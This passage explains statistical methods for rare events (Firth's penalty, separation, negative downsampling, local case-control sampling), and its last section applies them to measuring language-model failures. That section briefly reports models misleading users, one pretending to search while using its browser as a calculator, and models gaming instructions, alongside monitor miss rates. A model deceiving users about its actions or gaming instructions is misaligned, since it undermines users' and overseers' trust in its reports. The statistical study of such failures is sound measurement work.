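Researchers also disagree about how to allow for lasting differences between countries, such as geography or history, that the data do not record. One option is fixed effects, which give each country or pair its own intercept. When events are rare, many countries have none, and the best-fitting intercept for such a country is minus infinity, so it drops out of the analysis. Cook, Hays and Franzese (2018), in *Fixed effects in rare events data*, describe how this became contentious in a 2001 symposium called "Dirty Pool", and report that many researchers have avoided fixed effects since.

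Cook and colleagues argue that losing these countries does not bias the coefficients, because a country whose outcome never changes provides no information about what makes the outcome change. Losing them does distort the estimated probabilities, however. Suppose 100 countries are each observed for 40 years, and 60 civil wars break out, all in the same 30 countries. The yearly risk is 1.5% across all 100 countries but 5% in those 30. A coefficient of 0.5 then corresponds to an increase of about 0.7 percentage points at the 1.5% risk and about 2.4 points at the 5% risk. Applying the second figure to all countries would exaggerate the effect more than threefold.

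They give all the countries without events one shared intercept and use Firth's method to keep it finite, so the full sample stays in the analysis. In their simulations, this estimated such effects better than the usual alternatives when the unrecorded differences were related to the predictors. The method assumes that every country would eventually have a civil war if researchers observed it for long enough. They consider this more plausible than assuming that countries do not differ or that their differences are unrelated to the predictors.

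Researchers who want to forecast conflict rather than explain it can use methods that do not depend on a logistic model. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) combines many decision trees to estimate a probability distribution for future conflict, so the forecast includes its own uncertainty.

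## Endometrial tumour grade: separation and Firth's penalty

In a fixed-effects model, a country that has never had a civil war has an intercept of minus infinity. A slope can likewise become infinite if everyone with some characteristic is a case. Statisticians call this problem separation. Heinze and Schemper (2002) proposed a remedy in *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression* and tried it on data from 79 women with endometrial cancer. The cases are the women with high-grade tumours, whose cells look very abnormal. One of the three predictors is neovascularization, the growth of new blood vessels.

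| | High grade | Low grade |
|---|---|---|
| New blood vessels | 13 | 0 |
| No new blood vessels | 17 | 49 |

All 13 women with new vessels had high-grade tumours. The odds ratio is (13 × 49) / (0 × 17), which is infinite.

### Why the likelihood keeps rising

Among the women without new vessels, 17 of 66 had high-grade tumours, so the fitted intercept is log(17/49), or −1.06. The table uses this intercept and shows the effect of increasing the slope for new vessels. The last column adds the penalty explained below.

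| Slope | Fitted probability of high grade with new vessels | Log-likelihood | Penalized log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.9% | −41.94 | −40.19 |
| 4 | 95.0% | −38.32 | −37.29 |
| 6 | 99.3% | −37.75 | −37.67 |
| 10 | 99.99% | −37.66 | −39.58 |

Increasing the slope always brings the fitted probability for the 13 women closer to the observed 100% and does not affect the fit for the other 66. The log-likelihood therefore rises toward −37.65 without reaching a maximum.

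This is quasi-complete separation, because the women without new vessels had tumours of both grades. In complete separation, the predictors sort everyone correctly. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, credit Albert and Anderson with proving in 1984 that at least one estimate is infinite if and only if the data have one of these two forms of separation. A combination of predictors can separate the data even if no single predictor does, so checking them one at a time may miss it.

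Software does not always report separation. A program stops when further steps barely improve the likelihood, and *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* notes that different stopping rules can produce very different estimates. In documentation hosted by the R Project, an ordinary logistic regression with all three predictors gives a slope of 18.19 for new vessels, with a standard error of 1,715.75. The usual Wald test divides the slope by its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.99. The strongest predictor in the data appears to have no effect, because the standard error grows much faster than the slope. Comparing likelihoods avoids this mistake. Adding new vessels to a model with no other predictors raises twice the log-likelihood by 29.6, far above the 3.84 needed for significance.

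One way to detect separation is to refit the model several times, allowing more iterations each time. In the R example, the standard error for new vessels grew to 23 million times its initial value, while the others less than doubled.

Separation usually reflects a small sample rather than a perfect predictor. In simulated dose-finding trials of a drug with no effect, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18% of trials with 49 patients, 3.4% of those with 98 and none of those with 490. Drawing too few controls can also cause separation. If 1% of non-cases have some characteristic, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 controls will have it. The estimated slope is then infinite if at least one case has it.

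### Firth's penalty

In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed maximizing a penalized log-likelihood,

log L(β) + ½ log |I(β)|, where I(β) = Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Here πᵢ is the fitted probability for person i, xᵢ is the column of that person's predictors, and the bars denote a determinant. I(β), the information matrix, measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. With new vessels as the only predictor, its determinant is

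13P₁(1 − P₁) × 66P₀(1 − P₀),

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of a high-grade tumour with and without new vessels. Adding half the logarithm of this to the log-likelihood is the same as multiplying the likelihood by the square root of the determinant. Apart from a constant, the result is

P₁^13.5 × (1 − P₁)^0.5 × P₀^17.5 × (1 − P₀)^49.5.

This is the ordinary likelihood for a table with one half added to each cell. The odds ratio is then (13.5 × 49.5) / (0.5 × 17.5), or 76.4, and the slope is 4.34. Adjusting for blood flow in the uterine artery and the thickness of the uterine lining reduces the slope to 2.93, an odds ratio of 19.

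The estimate is finite because P₁(1 − P₁) approaches zero as the slope grows, so its logarithm falls without limit. Beyond a certain point, each further unit of slope increases the penalty by about 0.5 and barely raises the log-likelihood. Heinze and Schemper conjectured from simulations that Firth's penalty always gives finite estimates, and Kosmidis and Firth proved it for any logistic model in which no predictor is a linear combination of the others.

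Firth designed the penalty to reduce bias, not to deal with separation. It removes the leading term of each coefficient's small-sample bias, the part that shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size. In the earlier example of two samples with 10 and 18 events, adding half an event and half a non-event to each sample brings the average log-odds to the correct value of −3.55.

### Why the interval should be lopsided

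A Wald interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. This symmetry suits the endometrial data poorly, because they are strong evidence against a small slope but weak evidence against a very large one. A profile likelihood interval follows the shape of the penalized likelihood, so it can be asymmetric. For each candidate slope, the program finds the values of the other coefficients that maximize the penalized likelihood, and it keeps the slope if twice the resulting penalized log-likelihood is within 3.84 of its overall maximum.

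With all three predictors, the Firth estimate of 2.93 has a standard error of 1.55, which gives a Wald interval of −0.11 to 5.97 and a p-value of 0.059. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2020) reports a profile interval of 0.61 to 7.85, which excludes zero and extends much further upwards than the Wald interval. As odds ratios, the profile limits are 1.8 and about 2,600.

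Šinkovec and colleagues also tested these intervals in simulations where up to 82% of datasets were separated. Coverage differed from 95% by more than simulation error in 11 of 54 comparisons, and was always too high, with a maximum of 97.9%. The errors were unbalanced because the upper limits were slightly too low. Kosmidis and Firth add that neither kind of interval can cover every possible slope. A given set of patients can produce only finitely many estimates, so a large enough true slope will lie outside all the intervals.

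### Overpredicting rare outcomes

Firth's method treats each record as if it came with h/2 extra events and h/2 extra non-events, where h measures the record's influence on its own prediction. These additions stabilize the slopes, but they also pull predicted probabilities towards one half.

The pull hardly matters for the endometrial data, where the average prediction is 37.7% and 38.0% of the tumours are high-grade. It matters more when the outcome is rare. Puhr and colleagues give an example with 5 events among 100 unexposed people and 1 among 5 exposed people, and propose two repairs:

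| Method | Unexposed | Exposed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% |
| FLIC | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| FLAC | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

FLIC, Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction, keeps the Firth slopes and re-estimates only the intercept, so that the predicted probabilities add up to the observed number of events. A case-enriched sample would still need a separate intercept correction for sampling.

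FLAC (Firth's logistic regression with added covariate) first calculates h from a Firth model. It then adds two copies of each record to the data, one with the original outcome and one with the opposite outcome, each weighted by h/2. An extra predictor marks the copies, and an ordinary logistic regression on the enlarged dataset gives the final estimates. The extra predictor accounts for the high event rate among the copies, so that rate no longer raises the predictions for real people.

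Puhr and colleagues' simulations used samples of 500, 1,400 or 3,000 records, with event rates from 1% to 10% and predictors that had no, weak or strong effects. The table covers the setting from the previous section, with 500 records, about 25 events and weak effects. It gives the root mean squared error of the predictions in percentage points, and the average bias and error of the standardized slopes.

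| Method | Excess in average prediction | Error of predictions | Bias of slopes | Error of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 4.0 | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| Firth | 18% | 4.3 | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| FLIC | 0 | 3.8 | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| FLAC | 0 | 3.6 | 0.016 | 0.24 |
| Ridge regression | 0 | 2.8 | 0.109 | 0.17 |

In the worst setting, Firth's average prediction was 19.4% too high. Both repairs removed this bias and gave more accurate individual predictions than Firth's method or maximum likelihood. Puhr and colleagues slightly prefer FLAC because its predictions had smaller errors. Ridge regression, which shrinks all the slopes towards zero, had the smallest errors but much more bias, and its confidence intervals were unreliable. Separation was rare in these simulations and the researchers excluded the few affected datasets, so the results do not show how the methods compare when it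 occurs.

### A prior that lowered a prevalence estimate

Firth's penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior, a distribution describing which coefficients are plausible before we see the data. Other weak priors can also bias an estimated prevalence, sometimes downwards. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) studied a survey of 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne in late 2020, of whom 77 tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. They used a regression to adjust for differences between donors and the city's population, and the estimated prevalence fell as they added covariates such as postcode and age.

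Adding covariates produced the decline when the model also had to estimate the antibody test's specificity, for which the main evidence was 3 false positives among 800 blood samples from before the pandemic. The decline did not appear when Kuh and colleagues ignored errors in the test or treated its specificity as known, so the rare-events bias of logistic regression was not the cause.

Each covariate had a weak prior, but together these priors implied a stronger prior on the overall prevalence, concentrated near 0.5. As the model grew, the estimated share of positive tests stayed the same while the estimated specificity fell, so the model attributed more of the positive tests to error and fewer to real infections. This happened even though one might expect the implied prior to raise the prevalence estimate.

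When few people are infected, small changes in specificity have a large effect on the estimated prevalence. With the measured specificity of 99.6% and sensitivity of 95.1%, the 77 positives imply a prevalence of about 1.3%. A specificity of 99.0% would imply 0.6%. Kuh and colleagues attributed the decline to this feedback between parts of the model, not to any single fault, and found that it weakened with more data on specificity. Analysts can look for the problem by checking whether the specificity estimate changes as they add covariates.

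### Other ways to handle separation

Some programs drop the separating predictor. One of Allison's readers found that Stata had omitted such a predictor along with 191 records. Dropping both is defensible if researchers care only about the other slopes. Once the slope for new vessels is infinite, the 13 women with new vessels have a fitted probability of 100% whatever their other characteristics, so leaving them out does not change the maximum likelihood estimates for blood flow and lining thickness. Dropping the predictor but keeping the women is harder to justify, because the other slopes may then reflect some of its association with grade. Neither approach estimates the slope for new vessels, which may be the main interest.

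Separation is also less harmful when researchers want to estimate a risk difference instead of a slope. In the endometrial data, maximum likelihood gives risks of 100% and 25.8%, a difference of 74 percentage points. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) found in simulations that separation caused by covariates did not materially affect estimates of the risk difference.

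Exact logistic regression avoids large-sample approximations by considering every way of distributing the 30 high-grade tumours among the 79 women. If new vessels were unrelated to grade, the chance that all 13 women who had them would have high-grade tumours would be about 1 in 2.2 million. The exact 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 7.5 to infinity. The usual point estimate is infinite, so programs often report the odds ratio at which a result this extreme would have a 50% chance, about 49 here.

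Allison recommends exact regression for very small samples and considers Firth's method less trustworthy for p-values and confidence intervals. Šinkovec and colleagues' simulations suggest this concern is smaller with profile intervals. Exact methods become impractical with large datasets or continuous predictors. If almost every patient has a different lining thickness, few or no alternative arrangements match the observed totals. *Solutions to problems of nonexistence of parameter estimates and sparse data bias* reports both difficulties in simulations of a related model for counts.

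Other priors also give finite estimates, but the result depends largely on the prior. With all three predictors, the prior in *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) gives an odds ratio of about 31 for new vessels, compared with 19 for Firth's. Ridge regression corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, and analysts often set the amount of shrinkage by testing how well the model predicts. This method can fail under separation, because a model with an infinite slope predicts the separated patients perfectly. Šinkovec and colleagues tried four common criteria with new vessels as the only predictor. Two led to no shrinkage, and the other two gave odds ratios above 1,000.

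A prior is easier to defend if researchers choose it before seeing the data, based on what they know about plausible effects. For example, a normal prior that puts 95% probability on odds ratios between 1/50 and 50 has a variance of about 4 on the log-odds scale. Firth's method does not require researchers to choose a prior, and its results do not depend on the units of the predictors, so it is a reasonable default when they have little outside knowledge.

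## Advertising clicks: discarding negatives and recalibrating

Firth's penalty helps when there are too few cases. Companies that predict clicks on online advertisements have millions of cases, which are ad views that lead to a click, but so many more non-cases that processing them all takes a lot of computation. Machine-learning researchers call cases positives and non-cases negatives. Discarding some negatives before training is called negative downsampling or undersampling.

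*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system Google used for search advertising. Each time someone searches, an auction decides which ads to show, in what order and at what price, based partly on the estimated probability of a click on each ad. The model was a logistic regression with billions of coefficients that had to make many billions of predictions a day. Engineers constantly update such models and test many variants, so they benefit repeatedly from a smaller training set.

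If one view in a thousand leads to a click, a million views contain 1,000 clicks and 999,000 negatives. Keeping every click and 1% of the negatives leaves 10,990 records, or 1.1% of the data, with about ten negatives per click. By the M/(M + 1) rule for controls, this sample has about 91% of the precision of the full data.

### Why the scores must be true probabilities

Clicks make up 9.1% of the smaller dataset, so a model trained on it gives scores that are far too high. The scores may still be in the right order, but an auction multiplies them by the bids, so their size matters too. Suppose one advertiser offers $1 per click for an ad with a 2% chance of a click, and another offers $5 for an ad with a 0.3% chance. The first ad is worth 2 cents per view and the second 1.5 cents. After training on 1% of the negatives, a perfect model would score the ads at 67% and 23%. Multiplying these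 by the bids gives 67 cents and $1.16, so the wrong ad would win.

Banks have the same problem with fraud alerts. If checking a transaction costs $5 and stopping a fraud saves $500, a check is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 1%. If a bank applied that 1% threshold to uncorrected scores from the same kind of sample, it would flag transactions with a true fraud probability as low as 0.01%, where a $5 check saves an average of 5 cents.

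### Facebook's formula

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system serving more than 750 million daily users and a million advertisers. Its model passed the output of decision trees to a logistic regression, and the combination outperformed either method alone by more than 3%. The downsampling rate had a significant effect on accuracy, and of the several rates the engineers tried, keeping 2.5% of the negatives worked best.

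To turn a score p from the downsampled data into a click probability q, they used

q = p / [p + (1 − p)/w],

where w is the share of negatives kept. This is the intercept correction in another form. Dividing q by 1 − q gives

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p),

and taking logarithms gives

log[q / (1 − q)] = log[p / (1 − p)] + log w.

The sampling fraction is 1 for clicks and w for negatives, so the intercept correction subtracts the log of their ratio, log(1/w), which is the same as adding log w. For w = 0.01, this lowers every log-odds by 4.61.

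| Score after downsampling | Click probability when w = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.99% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 49.7% |

The formula changes each score separately, so engineers can also use it with decision trees or neural networks, which have no single intercept to correct. It undoes only the effect of the sampling, so if the model's scores are wrong for the downsampled data, the corrected probabilities will be wrong too.

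### Google's weights

Google used inverse-probability weights instead. McMahan and colleagues kept every search in which someone clicked at least one ad, and a fraction r of the other searches. Ads from searches with a click had a weight of 1, and ads from the other searches had a weight of 1/r. As in the commuter surveys, these weights put the predicted probabilities on the right scale without a separate correction for sampling.

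Weights suit this design because Google sampled whole searches. Suppose 1,000 searches show four ads each, and 100 of them lead to one click. The 300 unclicked ads in those 100 searches all stay in the data. If r is 0.1, about 360 of the 3,600 ads in the other searches stay too. The overall share of negatives kept is 660/3,900, or 17%, but it would be higher for a topic such as shopping if people often click ads there. The weights correct for that difference, but a single value of w in Facebook's formula would not.

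McMahan and colleagues report that even fairly aggressive sampling affected accuracy very little, and that the exact value of r made little difference. They still needed a separate calibration step, because wrong modelling assumptions or missing information can make predictions too high or too low even without sampling. One calibration method replaced each prediction p with γp^κ, with γ and κ chosen to match observed click rates. A more flexible curve, required only to keep the predictions in the same order, significantly reduced the remaining errors at both ends of the range. They could not guarantee that calibration would work in general, because the predictions influence which ads people see and therefore what data the system collects next.

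### Does rebalancing improve predictions?

Many practitioners discard negatives because they expect a balanced dataset to produce a better model as well as one that takes less computation to train. Part of the apparent benefit comes from the threshold. When fraud is rare, a program that flags only transactions with a score above 50% may flag almost nothing. Training on all the fraud cases but only 1% of the legitimate transactions raises the scores, so the program catches more fraud. Lowering the threshold to 0.99% in a model trained on all the data would have the same effect if both models were accurate.

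Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When Is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*, separate two effects of undersampling. It distorts the probabilities, and it increases the model's variance because the model has fewer records to learn from. Facebook's formula reverses the distortion and leaves the ranking unchanged, because a higher p always gives a higher q, but it cannot restore the lost information. Pozzolo and colleagues conclude that the net benefit of undersampling is hard to predict because it varies with the data and the model.

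The correction itself can also go wrong. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines a popular alternative to the formula, Platt's scaling, which fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the first model's score. This regression can reproduce the exact correction, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of log w, if the score enters as log-odds, but not if it enters as a probability. For w = 0.01, a regression on the probability that is correct at scores of 10% and 50% would convert a score of 99% to a probability of 13% instead of the correct 50%.

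None of this gives a general reason to expect rebalancing to improve predictions once the probabilities are correct. If the model is correctly specified and fitted by maximum likelihood, extra negatives can only add information in large samples. Facebook's best result, from keeping 2.5% of negatives, may therefore reflect its particular model and training method. The dependable benefit of discarding negatives is that training takes less computation.

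### How little the discarded negatives add

Wang proved that precision depends on the number of positives, which is why discarding negatives can save so much computation. In his simulations, the full data grew from 1,000 records with about 20 positives to a million with about 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell by a factor of nine, close to the eightfold increase in positives and far less than the thousandfold increase in records.

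Another simulation used 100,000 records, about 0.4% of them positive. Keeping 0.5% of the negatives, or roughly one per positive, reduced precision considerably. Keeping more than 10%, or about 25 per positive, gave nearly the same precision as the full data.

The simulation also confirmed that the intercept correction is more precise than weighting on the same sample. Its advantage was clearest when few negatives were kept, and it disappeared as more were kept. Google therefore loses little precision by weighting if it keeps many negatives for each click.

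Wang calculated how much precision copying positives can cost. If each positive appears once plus a random number of extra times, averaging λ, and the analyst weights the copies correctly, the variance is multiplied by

1 + λ / (1 + λ)².

It is 25% higher when λ is 1, the worst case. The loss comes from chance differences in how often each positive appears. Copying every positive the same number of times would avoid it.

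Weighting can be the better choice when a company splits model fitting across many computers. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, considered giving every computer all the positives and a different share of the negatives, then averaging the estimates. With weights, the average can be as precise in large samples as one model fitted to all the data. Each computer's weighted objective is an unbiased estimate of the full-data objective, so the errors from dividing up the negatives largely cancel. Without weights, the average was less precise if each computer had too few negatives.

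### Local case-control sampling

Uniform downsampling keeps every negative with the same probability, although some are more useful than others. The model learns almost nothing when someone searching for beach holidays ignores an ad for snow tyres, but it learns more when the person was searching for snow tyres. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, propose keeping mainly the records that a rough model predicts badly.

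The method starts with a pilot logistic model, whose intercept α̃ and slopes β̃ give each record a predicted probability p̃(x). Each record stays in the sample with probability |y − p̃(x)|, which is 1 − p̃(x) for a positive and p̃(x) for a negative. The analyst fits an ordinary logistic regression to the remaining records and adds the pilot's coefficients to the new ones.

Adding them back is an intercept correction that varies with the predictors. The log ratio of the sampling fractions is

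log{[1 − p̃(x)] / p̃(x)} = −α̃ − β̃x,

so the log-odds in the sample are lower than those in the population by α̃ + β̃x. In the Brittany study, sampling fractions that varied with drinking would have biased the slope. Here the analyst chose the fractions and can remove their effect exactly.

Suppose the pilot predicts a 2% click rate for a group of 10,000 views, but the true rate is 4%. The sample keeps 98% of the 400 clicks (392) and 2% of the 9,600 negatives (192). The log-odds of a click in the sample are log(392/192), or 0.71. Adding the pilot's log-odds of −3.89 gives −3.18, which corresponds to the true rate of 4%. If the pilot had been right, the sample would have contained equal numbers of clicks and negatives.

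### Exactly twice the variance

With an accurate pilot, the outcome of every record in the sample is like the toss of a fair coin, whatever its predictors. This makes each record as informative as possible. In the full data, a record with probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p). It enters the sample with probability 2p(1 − p), and once there it contributes ½ × ½, or ¼. Its expected contribution is therefore

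2p(1 − p) × ¼ = ½p(1 − p),

half of what it was. Since this is true of every record, the variance of every coefficient is exactly twice that from the full data. The result holds in large samples if the logistic model is correct and the pilot is accurate and comes from separate data.

The saving is largest when outcomes are easy to predict. Suppose 50,000 web pages each have a 1% chance of being spam and another 50,000 each have a 99% chance. Ordinary case-control sampling offers no advantage, because the two classes are already equally common. Local case-control sampling keeps about 1,980 pages and doubles the variance relative to the full data set, whereas a random sample of the same size would multiply it by about 50.

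To gain precision, an analyst can multiply the selection probabilities by a constant c. Any record whose multiplied value exceeds 1 is always kept, with that value as its weight. The variance is then at most 1 + 1/c times that of the full data. With c = 5 it is at most 20% higher, and when positives are rare the sample is about three times as large as with c = 1. The rule for five controls per case also gives 20%, but it assumes that the predictors have no effect, which this bound does not.

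### When the model is wrong

Local case-control sampling has another advantage if the model is only an approximation. Fithian and Hastie give an invented example in which oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it, and lowers the risk for everyone else. A model without an interaction between oatmeal and family history has only one slope for oatmeal. The resulting odds ratio is 4.0 when the model is fitted to the whole population, but 0.44 when it is fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls, even after the intercept correction.

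The answer reverses because logistic regression fits most closely where probabilities are near one half. In the population, only people with a family history have an appreciable risk. Case-control sampling raises everyone's log-odds, which gives people without a family history more influence on the fit. Weighting would recover the population answer but lose precision, as described for the commuter surveys. Local case-control sampling also recovers it in large samples, provided the pilot converges to the population model.

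They compared the methods in two simulations, each repeated 1,000 times. The other methods received about twice as many records, to allow for the sample used to fit the pilot. The table shows the squared bias and the variance, summed across all the slopes.

| | Local case-control | Case-control, intercept corrected | Case-control, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model, squared bias | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.023 |
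| Wrong model, variance | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.16 |
| Correct model, variance | 0.039 | 0.87 | 1.7 |

The second simulation had 50 predictors that together made most outcomes easy to predict, which explains the more than twentyfold difference in variance. The gain was smaller on real data. In a collection of 350,000 web pages, about 60% spam, local case-control sampling kept roughly a tenth of the pages. In theory, its variance should have been twice the full-data variance, compared with five times for the standard methods. The actual results were reasonably close, though somewhat worse.

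The pilot doesn't need to be very precise. In the second simulation, it was fifty times less efficient than the final estimate. A company that refits its model daily can use the previous day's model as the pilot, and others can start with a weighted case-control sample. Fithian and Hastie don't guarantee that any particular pilot sample size is large enough. If the model is wrong and the pilot is also far from the best approximation, the final estimates can be biased.

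### Other models and a trillion-scale test

Local case-control sampling discards some positives, though few when positives are rare, and its correction, which adds coefficients back, requires a logistic model. *Surprise sampling* (2020) improves and extends the approach. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) keeps every positive and adapts the correction to other models, such as neural networks.

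If a negative with predictors x stays in the sample with probability π(x), the log-odds in the sample are

g(x) − log π(x),

where g(x) is the log-odds in the population. The program adds the known amount −log π(x) to the model's log-odds during training, then leaves it out when making predictions. With uniform sampling, π(x) is w everywhere and this is again the intercept correction.

They also worked out which negatives to keep. For a weighted analysis, the best π(x) is proportional to the predicted probability of a positive multiplied by a measure of how strongly the record affects the coefficients. This resembles Neyman allocation in the Wilms tumour study. If that measure takes too much computation, sampling in proportion to the predicted probability alone still does better than uniform sampling.

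Weighting loses some of this advantage, because the most informative negatives have the highest chance of selection and so get the smallest weights. It can also be unstable, since a negative kept with probability 0.0001 has a weight of 10,000, whereas the correction term −log π(x) is 9.2. Wang and colleagues proved that their correction is at least as precise as weighting in large samples and has the smallest variance in a broad class of estimators.

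They tested this on simulated datasets of 500,000 records, with about 400 negatives per positive. When the sample kept 2% of the negatives, or about eight per positive, the corrected estimate was close to the full-data estimate. It also stayed accurate when they deliberately distorted the pilot, while local case-control sampling became much less accurate.

The largest test drew on more than 300 billion ad views from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, with about 80 negatives per click. The researchers couldn't store all of this data, so they first discarded 80% of the negatives at random, which left about 60 billion records. A neural network turned the 299 input features into 256 numbers for a logistic regression. Training took up to two days on 1,200 processor cores.

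The researchers judged each method by how often it gave a higher score to a clicked ad than to an unclicked one. When the samples kept 1% to 5% of the original negatives, choosing negatives by predicted probability did significantly better than choosing them uniformly. The advantage narrowed at 0.1% to 0.8%, where positives outnumbered negatives, but the correction still clearly beat weighting. The differences were small by ordinary standards, though the researchers say a gain of 0.05 percentage points can bring in significant revenue. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so the test didn't show whether the probabilities were accurate enough for bidding.

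Keeping some easy negatives in the data worked better than selecting only the hardest ones. The researchers did this by setting a minimum probability of selection, and a moderate minimum gave better results than a tiny one or uniform sampling.

The theory also assumes that positives are rare for every combination of predictors. Using a phone while driving fits this assumption, because it raises the risk of a crash but most such journeys still end safely. Wang and colleagues give COVID-19 as an exception, because infection may be rare in the population but common among people who live with an infected relative. Discarding negatives from such a group loses useful information.

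## Language model failures: applying the designs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes invent facts, write insecure code or mislead users about what they have done. Serious failures are much rarer than advertising clicks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to check replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave to ChatGPT users. The grader found harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies and extremist content in about 5. Researchers who need many failures therefore collect them deliberately, and what they can learn depends on which other replies they collect for comparison.

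### Cases without controls

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot's failure could harm the company that deployed it. These are cases without controls, so they cannot give an odds ratio. If 40 of the 68 were long, for example, we could not tell whether length mattered without knowing what share of ordinary conversations are long.

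RealHarm also contains 68 "safe" conversations. Le Jeune and colleagues made these by having a language model rewrite the chatbot's replies and then editing the results by hand, so they are not controls in the usual sense. Because each safe version keeps the user's messages, comparing the two versions cannot show which requests lead to failures.

Publicity also affects which failures enter the collection. Almost 90% of the incidents mainly damaged the deployer's reputation, and Le Jeune and colleagues attribute this partly to their reliance on public reports. If invented facts were 50 times as common as abusive outbursts, but an outburst were 100 times as likely to make the news, the collection would contain two outbursts for every invented fact.

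Recording successes as well as failures avoids these problems. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about linked tables, half of them designed to require a longer chain of lookups. The model got 52 of those 80 questions wrong (65%) and 6 of the other 80 (7.5%). The odds ratio is (52 × 74) / (6 × 28), or 22.9. Because this is a small cohort, the risk ratio can also be calculated, and it is 8.7.

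### Matched pairs

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built a dataset to test monitors, which are models that check another model's output for misbehaviour. The dataset pairs each of 1,505 failures with an acceptable answer to the same task, as in a matched case-control study. For failures caused by a misleading hint, they kept only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the hint. They counted a model as gaming its instructions only if two experts agreed that it had.

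Any factor that both members of a pair share cancels out of the comparison, as it did in the matched study of oestrogens. The pairs can therefore show whether a monitor's output depends on the answer rather than the topic, but not which tasks lead models to misbehave.

Yang and colleagues report each monitor's miss rate, the share of failures it overlooks, and its false alarm rate, the share of acceptable answers it flags. As in the study of acutely ill children, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common cases are in the data. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of failures and flags 5% of acceptable answers. On the benchmark, 94% of its alarms would be correct, but if one output in 10,000 were a failure, only 0.16% of them would be correct.

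The same problem arises when researchers search the web for text in rare languages. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) repeats an example of a classifier with 99% precision on balanced data. Even if the classifier wrongly accepted only 0.01% of documents in other languages, a search of 100 billion documents would return 10 million false positives and 9,900 correct results.

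### Prompts that caused earlier failures

Developers also test new models on prompts that made earlier models fail. OpenAI calls its set Challenging Prompts. The table compares GPT-5.4's failures on these prompts with its failures in real traffic, using figures from Williams and colleagues.

| Failure | Challenging Prompts | Real traffic, per 100,000 replies | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
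| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |

No single correction can convert the first rate into the second, because the ratio between them varies so much between categories. The ratio also changes between models; for hateful content, it was about 420 for GPT-5.1 and 120 for GPT-5.2. The prompts are cases from older models, and a new model may fail on different prompts.

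Williams and colleagues instead took a random sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. They compared both methods on 13 occasions when a failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. They predicted the correct direction of change in 12 cases with the random sample and in 7 with the Challenging Prompts. The predicted rates were less reliable. For one failure, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2.

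A random sample needs no reweighting, but a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause failures and then correcting for the bias. This would be two-phase sampling, but they describe it only as future work.

### Correcting a failure detector

Suppose developers train a detector on equal numbers of failures and non-failures, and that one output in 10,000 is a failure in use. With ȳ = 0.5 and τ = 0.0001, the intercept correction subtracts

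log[(0.9999 / 0.0001) × (0.5 / 0.5)] = log 9,999 = 9.21

from the log-odds. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 9,999 gives odds of 0.0009, or a probability of about 0.09%.

| Detector's score | Probability if 1 in 10,000 fail | Probability if 1 in 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.98% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 50% | 91% |

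An output with a score of 0.9 is nine times as likely to be a failure as an average output, but it is still almost certainly harmless.

The correction requires a known failure rate. Measurements like OpenAI's can supply one, but it has to be up to date. The rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, so a detector still using the old rate would have given probabilities less than a fifth of what they should have been.

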